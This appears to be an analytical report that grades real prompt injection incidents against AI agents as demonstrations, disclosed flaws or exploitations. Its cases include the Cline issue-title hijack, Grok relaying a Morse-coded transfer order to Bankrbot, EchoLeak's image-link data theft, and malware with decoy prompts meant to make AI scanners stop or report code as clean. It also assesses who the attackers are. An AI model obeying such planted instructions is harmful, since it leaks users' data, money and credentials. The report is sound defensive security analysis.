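Attackers have hijacked a few deployed agents with real effects, but most well-known cases are researchers' demonstrations or flaws with no known victims. In February 2026, an attacker released an unauthorised version of a popular programming tool, probably after hijacking a coding agent, and people downloaded it about 4,000 times. In May, someone used a public post to make an AI payment bot transfer at least $150,000 in cryptocurrency.

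### Three grades of evidence

Headlines use the same words for very different events, so it helps to sort the cases by what happened:

- In a demonstration, researchers make an attack work on a live product or a close copy of it.
- A disclosed flaw is a weakness that the product's maker has acknowledged, usually with a fix, and that has no known victims.
- In an exploitation, an outside attacker uses a weakness, with real effects.

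A case can move from one grade to another. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's office assistant, began as a demonstration and became a disclosed flaw when Microsoft confirmed it. The planted instructions that scans have found on web pages and in emails don't belong to any of these grades, because their presence doesn't show that an agent followed them.

### The GitHub issue that hijacked a coding agent

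Chen and colleagues begin their SecPO paper with an incident in which an attacker hijacked a coding agent through the title of a GitHub issue. They cite Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), which describes an attack on Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about 5 million installs.

On 21 December 2025, Cline gave an AI agent the job of reading and responding to new issues on GitHub, a website where developers share code. An issue is a public report of a bug or a request. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and could read Cline's code, search the web and run commands on a temporary machine. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue.

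The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a store of temporary files with another automated process, which published a trial version of Cline every night. That process held the tokens (in effect, passwords) needed to publish. An attacker who got the agent to run a command could tamper with the shared files, then steal the tokens when the nightly process loaded those files.

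In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) says he reported this weakness to Cline on 1 January and followed up three times without getting a proper answer. He published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

Khan had tried the injection on his own copy of Cline's repository. It worked every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break in the 2026 Gray Swan contest, but Cline's set-up made the attack much easier. The software pasted each issue's title into the agent's instructions, so there was little to indicate that the title came from a stranger. Khan also didn't have to hide the result from a user, which most contestants had to do.

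Someone else had apparently found the weakness before Khan published. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reconstructs the events from a public archive of GitHub activity. In late January, an unknown account opened an issue containing a prompt injection, closed it and changed its title to "user error". The account opened and closed more test issues over the next few days. Khan found signs of tampering in the nightly process between 31 January and 3 February. In a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

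On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to hold working tokens. Cline told him the next day that it had cancelled them all, but it had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline replaced that version and cancelled the token about eight hours later.

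LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a blog post's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Some may be repeat or automated downloads, so the number of people affected could be smaller. Cline describes the impact as low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and nobody took any user data. The blog post stresses that OpenClaw has full access to the system it runs on. The attacker could just as easily have installed something harmful.

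Cline was exploited, but nobody has proved that the attack began with a prompt injection. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. Cline's own account explains what an attacker could have done with an issue title but doesn't say what its records show. Chen and colleagues state the hijacking as fact. A hijacking is by far the most likely explanation, given the sequence of planted issue, tampering and stolen token.

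Cline has since removed its issue-reading agents, stopped its publishing processes from using shared temporary files, and replaced its long-lived tokens. It concluded that letting a model run commands while reading strangers' text was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

### Grok, Bankrbot and a message in Morse code

Grok is the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot is an AI agent that transfers cryptocurrency when users ask it to in ordinary language. The service behind Bankrbot automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and Grok's account had one.

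CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reconstructs the attack from posts on X and the public transaction record. In early May 2026, the attacker posted a message in Morse code. Grok decoded it, and its public reply contained a plain request for Bankrbot to send tokens to the attacker. Bankrbot then sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000.

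Grok had only translated a puzzle, which is harmless in itself. The theft worked because Bankrbot treated anything Grok's account posted as an order from the wallet's owner. An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored Grok's replies for this reason, but its developers left that rule out when they rewrote the agent. They have since added a stronger block.

A Bankr developer said 80% of the money had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. The tokens came from the wallet attached to Grok's account, and CryptoSlate did not identify any ordinary customer who lost money. It reported that a spending limit or a list of approved recipients could have reduced or prevented the loss.

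OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) classifies the theft as harm that has already happened. That claim is better supported than the OECD monitor's entry on Zscaler's web pages, because anyone can check this transfer on the blockchain. The evidence for the Morse code method is weaker, because the original post disappeared before CryptoSlate could examine it and the account relies on what other people wrote at the time.

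### An attack on Amazon Q that failed to run

A real attacker can also get into a product without harming anyone. In July 2025, an outsider submitted a change to the public code of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant, and the change passed Amazon's checks. It added a prompt telling the assistant to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. The altered version was available for two days, and the attacker reportedly wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater", not to destroy anything (Fortune, 2025).

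Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), found that the malicious code had reached users but couldn't run because of a syntax error. It withdrew the version and told users to remove it. An attacker did use the flaw, but no assistant is known to have followed the prompt, so this case belongs with the flaws that have no known victims. Unlike in most prompt injections, the attacker put the instruction in the product's own code rather than in a document the assistant would read later.

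### EchoLeak and other disclosed flaws

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and any company files they can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal some of this material by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains the method. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the stranger's email along with relevant documents and follow the email's instructions, putting confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software requested the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

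The attack got past a prompt injection detector, a filter that removed outside links, and a rule limiting which websites the software could contact. The email read like an ordinary business message, so the detector missed it.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. Aim reported the flaw privately, Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the public learned of it in June. Severity scores measure what an attack could do, not how often anyone has used it. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while America's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

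*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar flaw in Superhuman, an email assistant. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email could make the assistant send an attacker the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. The company treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw. Copilot and Superhuman both restricted which websites images could come from, but the data escaped through a site that each trusted, a Microsoft service for Copilot and a Google service for Superhuman.

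AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) confirms another set of flaws, which a researcher had described in blog posts. Either coding assistant could run some commands without asking for approval if a user with a chat open directed it to open a malicious file. Because the attack depended on the user doing this, an attacker would have needed more luck than with EchoLeak.

### The demonstrations of 2026

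Researchers showed many more attacks during 2026, often on products that millions of people use. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) tested the assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a customer €0.02 with a payload in the payment's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and presented a phishing message tailored to that customer. The assistant didn't move money, so a thief would still have had to fool the customer, but people are more likely to trust a message that appears inside their banking app.

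*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in June that researchers at Tenet Security had found ways to trick coding agents into running an attacker's code. A month later, four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). One of them, Manifold Security, found that another browser extension could fake a user's click in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and start a built-in task that made the assistant read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. If the user had told the assistant to act without asking, it did so silently.

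The Chrome attack hijacks an agent, but it is barely a prompt injection, because the attacker plants no text and the agent runs a task that Anthropic wrote. The victim must also have installed the hostile extension. Counting the attack with EchoLeak would make prompt injection look more common than it is, though it would expose the user's private mail just as much as EchoLeak would.

ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises an October demonstration by Zenity Labs on AgentCore, a service for running agents on Amazon's cloud. The researchers injected instructions into a publicly accessible agent and obtained its credentials. By default, those credentials also gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including their private conversations and long-term memories.

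OpenAI's test of GPT-Red on a vending-machine agent was also a demonstration. Most of the other demonstrations, like many of the reports on planted payloads, come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. The demonstrations are useful evidence of what an attacker could do, but they can't show how often anyone does it.

Criminals have made similar attempts. On 22 October 2026, the email security company Sublime Security saw a wave of emails with false invoices for around $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes invisible text in the emails, intended for any AI agent that summarised or acted on them. Neither this attack nor the phishing campaign that Barracuda reported the same month has a known victim.

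The table lists the main cases and their grades.

| Case | What the agent could read | What the agent could do | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | GitHub issues, Cline's code | Run commands | Exploitation, probably by injection |
| Grok and Bankrbot | Public posts on X | Transfer cryptocurrency | Exploitation |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | The user's files | Run commands, manage cloud resources | Disclosed flaw, after a failed attack |
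| EchoLeak | The user's emails and company files | Put images in its answers | Disclosed flaw |
| Superhuman | The user's inbox | Put images in its answers | Disclosed flaw |
| bunq | Bank transactions | Write to the customer | Demonstration |
| Claude for Chrome | Gmail, documents, calendar | Carry out built-in tasks | Demonstration |
| AgentCore | Other agents' conversations and memories | Change other agents | Demonstration |

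### Is "promptware" already in use?

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has developed into a new kind of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages:

1. The attacker's instructions reach the model.
2. They overcome the model's safety training or other restrictions.
3. They make the model find out what it has access to.
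4. They survive into later sessions, for example in the agent's memory.
5. The agent fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. The attack spreads to other agents, programs or users.
7. The agent does the intended harm, such as stealing data.

Few attacks need every stage. Brodt and colleagues examined 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026 and report that at least 21 passed through four or more stages. Their table lists 22, of which 13 reached four stages, nine reached five, and none went further. The share with at least four stages rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024, then to 15 of 21 from January 2025 to January 2026. The last increase, from 58% to 71%, could easily be chance in a sample this small.

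Almost all the cases in the paper are researchers' demonstrations or flaws that researchers disclosed, although it calls the more elaborate attacks "campaigns". The paper reports money changing hands in only one case. In November 2024, someone persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to release about $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Freysa was a public game in which people paid for the chance to persuade the agent to hand over its prize money, so the winner was playing by the rules. That attack had only three stages, and none of the 22 longer attacks was a known criminal campaign.

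The number of stages an attack reaches depends partly on the definition of persistence. Brodt and colleagues count an email as persistent if it stays in the mailbox, where an assistant may retrieve it again, so EchoLeak reaches four stages. If persistence required a change to the agent's memory, settings or another lasting part of the system, five of the 22 cases would fall to three stages.

The list does show that researchers have learned to link several steps into one attack on real products. Half of the 2024 cases involved persistence, compared with none in 2023. In two cases, the hijacked assistant kept returning to the attacker for new instructions. The Cline attack, which came shortly after the paper, probably used a similar chain. If the attacker got in through the injection, the attack moved from an issue to the agent, then to the nightly process, and finally to users' computers.

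### Why confirmed harm may be undercounted

The Grok and Freysa transfers are recorded on a blockchain that anyone can check, and Cline's altered version appeared in a public software registry. An assistant that leaked one company's emails would leave no such public record. The most common harms may therefore be missing from the confirmed cases because they are harder to see.

Many attackers also conceal their attacks. The EchoLeak email told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. *Nothing to See Here* (Padilla Soqui, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an email made an agent steal login keys, conceal its own commands, and persuade the user to approve the theft. The person who planted the issue at Cline later changed its title, and investigators could recover the original only from an independent archive, which private mailboxes don't have.

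A company's logs may not reveal a hijacking either. ShadowLeak, a demonstration on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, used an email to make the tool search a Gmail inbox and send out what it found. The researchers reported that it worked every time in controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the data left from the provider's servers, not from the user's computer. The theft could therefore be missing from the user's browser and from an employer's monitoring records, leaving only the provider well placed to notice it.

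A statement that nobody has exploited a flaw is hard to interpret. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said EchoLeak had not been exploited, while Reddy and Gujral report only that there was no evidence of exploitation. The weaker wording is safer, but its value depends on how far back Microsoft's records go and whether they would show the attack, which neither account explains.

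Providers can also fix flaws without telling anyone. Microsoft repaired Copilot on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install and would not have noticed the fix if the company had stayed silent. AWS seems to have removed the malicious prompt from Amazon Q on 18 July 2025, five days before the press reported it, according to Tom's Hardware. Early statements from a company under attack can also be wrong, even when made in good faith. AWS first said that the code had not affected any users. It later found that the code had reached their machines automatically, according to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*. Cline told Khan that no action was needed, and six days later the attacker used its token.

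None of this proves that there are many hidden victims. Missing money is hard to overlook, even with poor logs. A company that paid a false invoice for $88,000 would probably find out eventually, but it might blame the employee and never learn that an AI summary had made the invoice look genuine. The count is most likely to miss stolen data and fraud that investigators attribute to human error.

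## Who are the attackers, and what resources do they have?

Most people who plant prompt injections have little skill and spend almost nothing. AI companies and researchers testing models with permission run the largest efforts on public record. Criminals have started to sell injection tools, and some hackers, including groups aligned with Russia and North Korea, put injections in malware. Those injections mostly target the AI tools that inspect suspicious code, and the companies that found them don't report that any worked.

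| Actor | Aim | Skill and budget | Access to the target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pranksters and site owners | Jokes, protest, keeping AI crawlers away | Very little of either | Usually none | Thousands of payloads on public pages |
| Search manipulators | Recommendations for a product or site | Low | Can question public assistants | Many payloads, effect mostly unknown |
| Fraudsters | Payments, passwords | Low to moderate | Can practise on their own accounts | Payloads on websites and in emails, one large theft |
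| Tool sellers | Subscription fees | Some programming skill | Can practise on their own accounts | Adverts and sample files, no known victims |
| Supply-chain attackers | Passwords and keys to use or sell | High skill, income from earlier thefts | Can change code that AI tools read | Many thefts, mostly without prompt injection |
| State-aligned groups | Spying, hiding malware | High skill, probably large budgets | Unknown | Injections in two pieces of malware |
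| Researchers and laboratories | Finding weaknesses | From one person to a huge training run | Often the product or model itself | Detailed publications |

### Using AI agents and attacking them

News stories about "AI attacks" mix cases where a hacker uses an AI agent to break into ordinary computers with cases where a hacker attacks somebody else's AI agent, for example with a prompt injection. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), a report from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, distinguishes the first kind, AI as a tool, from the second, AI as a target.

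In the most dramatic cases of 2026, attackers used AI as a tool. The May report describes a group with suspected links to China that used AI agents to look for weaknesses at a Japanese technology firm. In September, Google described a criminal who broke into a company's cloud systems and then used a team of AI agents to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in under six hours (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*). *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that by November Google had seen an attack that ran without human direction.

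Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also reported a rise in intrusions by hackers who use AI that month. The victims of such intrusions may not use AI themselves, so the rise doesn't show that attacks on AI agents are growing.

Loose terminology could also lead readers to conclude that states are already running prompt injection campaigns. The May report shows a prompt in which state-linked hackers told Gemini that they were security researchers, and the caption calls this "a simple form of prompt injection". Most researchers would call it a jailbreak, because the hackers were Gemini's users and wanted its help.

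The two activities do draw on some of the same resources. Google found hackers pooling accounts and automatically signing up for free trials to get cheap, anonymous access to the best commercial models. Anyone trying to copy Google DeepMind's swarm would need the same kind of access, and would still have to get the models to write attacks.

### Site owners, search manipulators and a cloud company

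Pranksters and site owners can attempt an injection with one sentence on a web page. They seldom learn whether it worked, and a site owner who wants to turn crawlers away loses nothing if it fails. Search manipulators have more to gain and can adapt more easily, because they can ask a public assistant for a recommendation and see whether their page changed the answer. Even so, most of the payloads researchers have found on the web come from a few copied templates.

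A large organisation can use equally simple methods. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes how the Chinese cloud provider sent instructions to an AI agent run by one of its customers, a developer. The developer was using Alibaba's official command-line tool when ordinary queries began to return errors. Some of the errors included a long block of English text with a request that the agent send back the user's login name, email address and network address, along with the agent's own instructions and list of tools.

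The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the server had a valid Alibaba certificate. The text appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifier. Alibaba then confirmed that it had sent the text to counter suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop returning such prompts. The developer's agent did not supply anything, and there is no sign that any other agent did.

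Few attackers have such good access. The agent had already queried Alibaba's servers and was waiting for a response, so Alibaba didn't have to lure it to a page. Yet the payload was little more than a direct request for the data.

### Fraudsters and the people who sell them tools

The most profitable fraud so far also took more insight than money. Whoever took at least $150,000 from the wallet attached to Grok's account had noticed that one AI system obeyed another's public posts. The fake software sites that Zscaler found required more work but were still cheap to make.

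Criminals who lack the skill to attack AI agents may soon be able to rent tools that do it for them. In July 2026, the email security company Proofpoint reported in *Notes from Underground* that it had found such tools for sale on closed criminal forums, at prices starting around $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with hidden instructions. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) drew on this research in August to report that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents.

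Proofpoint examined sample files from the tools as well as adverts, and concluded that criminals were actively testing hidden text. But it calls the methods "still experimental" and says it has yet to see hidden-text injections used regularly or on a large scale. It doesn't report any victims, how many people bought the tools, or how often the attacks succeeded. The sellers may have made money, but the evidence doesn't show that anyone has profited from the technique.

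The samples mix crude wording with cleverer delivery. One PDF contains a blunt command to send every spreadsheet to an outside address, but the command is in a part of the file that an agent might never read, and the best-defended models already resist most blunt commands. The calendar tool is more worrying because the victim's software adds the invitation to the calendar automatically. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings could then read the payload even if the victim never opened or accepted the invitation. Sellers also plan to put payloads in online adverts, which could appear on sites the criminals don't control.

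These tools save a buyer the work of making files. Finding words that get a defended assistant to act is harder, and nothing in the samples suggests that the sellers have done it.

Buyers can't rely on adverts for criminal chatbots either. Rapid7 (2026) notes that there is little independent evidence of what one of them, GhostGPT, can do. Rapid7 also treats WormGPT, a similar product whose creator closed it in 2023, as a case study in how long a criminal brand can last. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more forum posts from people who want to hire or work with AI specialists, including prompt engineers. That suggests a shortage of skill, but the prompt engineers could just as well be wanted for writing phishing emails as for prompt injection.

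### Software supply-chain attackers

Some of the most capable criminals in this field attack the software supply chain, the shared code that developers build into their own programs. A hacker who alters one popular package can reach everyone who installs it. Because AI coding agents install packages and read their files, these hackers can also get an agent to read their text without first breaking into the victim's computer.

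A group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility in March 2026 for altering several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to different AI providers. Google Threat Intelligence Group says TeamPCP got in through altered packages and malicious code contributions, stole cloud keys and GitHub tokens, and made money by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that TeamPCP also collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

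None of those methods requires a model to obey planted text. Google concluded in May that attackers had "not yet achieved breakthrough capabilities" against the security of leading models, and were instead using ordinary supply-chain tactics to attack AI systems. Google sells one of those models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the Cline case fits it. The attacker there probably exploited a careless set-up and didn't need a breakthrough against the model.

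Supply-chain attackers have since started using prompt injections, mainly to hide their malware. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes Python packages, found in June, that contained fake instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. A security scanner built on a language model might refuse to continue after reading that text and never reach the malicious code. As in other injections, the model reacts to text it was supposed to inspect, though it doesn't obey the attacker in the usual sense. A model trained to refuse readily could be more vulnerable to this attack.

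ESET, a Slovak security company, lists other variants. One package contained instructions for any model reading it to report the code as clean. Another repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the scanner's limit on how much text it could read. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google also reported attempts to manipulate AI coding assistants, so scanners aren't the only targets.

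It isn't clear who was behind the June packages. Researchers had linked earlier waves to TeamPCP, but somebody leaked the source code of the worm it used, and any competent programmer could then adapt it. In August, Australian police arrested two alleged members of the group, aged 21 and 23. If the allegations are right, the group affected companies around the world without a government's budget.

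### States

Public sources attribute prompt injections to state-aligned hackers in two cases. In both, the injection was part of malware and targeted AI tools that analyse malware. No public source appears to have blamed a state for a campaign to hijack working AI agents. In February, Google (2026) said it had not seen direct attacks on leading models or generative AI products by "advanced persistent threat" groups, a term for skilled, long-running hacking teams that often work for governments.

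In the first case, ESET caught UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, attacking a target in Ukraine. The group's script contained a comment asking for help with building a nuclear weapon. Comments have no effect when a script runs, so the only plausible purpose of this one was to make an AI scanner refuse to read further. ESET calls it "a very simple attempt at prompt injection". Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* goes further than ESET by calling the group Russian state hackers. It reports that UAC-0099 has passed targets to Sandworm, a group linked to Russian military intelligence.

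SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) examines a more carefully planned attack, in a program that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as a full disk or an expired login. They are formatted to look as if they came from the software running an AI malware-analysis tool, and might cause the tool to abandon its analysis. Whoever wrote them evidently knew how such tools assemble their prompts. SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a North Korea-aligned cluster, because Apple's detection rules place it in a malware family that SentinelLABS already associates with the country.

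Each case is based on an injection in a single file, so neither is a campaign of prompt injections. The groups also did not invent the idea. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) had described a malware prototype with an injection aimed at AI analysts a year earlier, and found that the injection failed against some models.

States have the resources to do more. Google watched APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model to study known software flaws and check attack code. Running an automated search for injections takes similar persistence. But the groups in Google's reports have put that effort into finding weaknesses in ordinary software or, in the case of one Chinese group, stealing AI research from North American institutions.

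This is weak evidence that states aren't attacking agents, because an intelligence service would have every reason to hide such an attack.

### Are the attackers well resourced?

The tests of 2026 show that attackers need skill, many tries or a strong model to break the best-defended systems. They don't show who is attacking systems in use, where most of the payloads found come from people with few resources. As far as anyone can see, attackers with more resources haven't put much of them into prompt injection. UAC-0099, for example, wrote a comment that required little skill.

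Laboratories spend far more on attacks than criminals are known to. No criminal is known to have used anything like the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-Red. Even the $20,000 that Zhang and colleagues spent on seven experts would pay for a $150-a-month injection tool for 11 years.

Independent researchers can achieve a lot with few resources. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how Johann Rehberger, working alone, published one report a day in August 2025 on flaws in products including ChatGPT, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Rehberger is unusually skilled and could study the products directly. Models have improved since then, but many of the weaknesses that let a hijacked agent do harm lie in the software around the model, where one careful person can still find them.

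The comparison between laboratories and criminals is also biased, because criminals and spies hide the kind of work that laboratories publish. The largest documented efforts are tests, but other large efforts could have gone undocumented.

### Will criminals follow as attacks get cheaper?

Most criminals don't need to become good at prompt injection if a few experts sell them working payloads. A seller as talented as the few people who dominated the 2026 Gray Swan contest could supply thousands of customers. Cheap models that will write attacks, published research code and stolen AI logins reduce the cost of attacks further.

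Criminals also copy methods that work. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google expects others to imitate TeamPCP now that the group's malware is public. The rewards of an attack should grow as more people give agents access to their email and money. Proofpoint expects more criminals to attack AI applications as the number of worthwhile targets increases.

The opposing case is that criminals already have profitable methods. Proofpoint suspects that they haven't changed their habits because deceiving people still works so well. In its annual Digital Defense Report, Microsoft (2026) similarly finds that attackers are already targeting AI but still often get in by exploiting people. It expects the most significant threats of the next year to be attacks on the open-source supply chain, attacks on edge devices (such as routers, which connect networks to the internet), and the use of AI to strengthen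 other attacks. Prompt injection isn't on that list, though the report covers only the period up to June 2026, before Proofpoint published its findings.

Prompt injection is also unreliable for thieves. A stolen password works until somebody changes it, while a payload may work on one assistant and fail on the next, and its author may never find out why. AI is also making phishing and ordinary hacking cheaper. A criminal who can use agents to steal thousands of passwords in an afternoon has less reason to spend that time trying to get one password from somebody else's agent. Criminals would switch only if prompt injection became cheaper or more profitable than these other methods, which are also improving.

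For now, the second case is stronger for attacks that depend entirely on hijacking a well-defended agent. But criminals can also add prompt injection to attacks that work without it. Adding a hidden paragraph to a phishing email takes almost no effort, and the email can still fool its human reader if the assistant ignores the paragraph. A decoy comment in malware is just as easy to add, and the malware can still work if the comment fails. Prompt injection will probably spread first as an addition to attacks that criminals already know how to carry out. That could change if people let agents handle their mail and payments unsupervised, because attackers would have fewer people to deceive.
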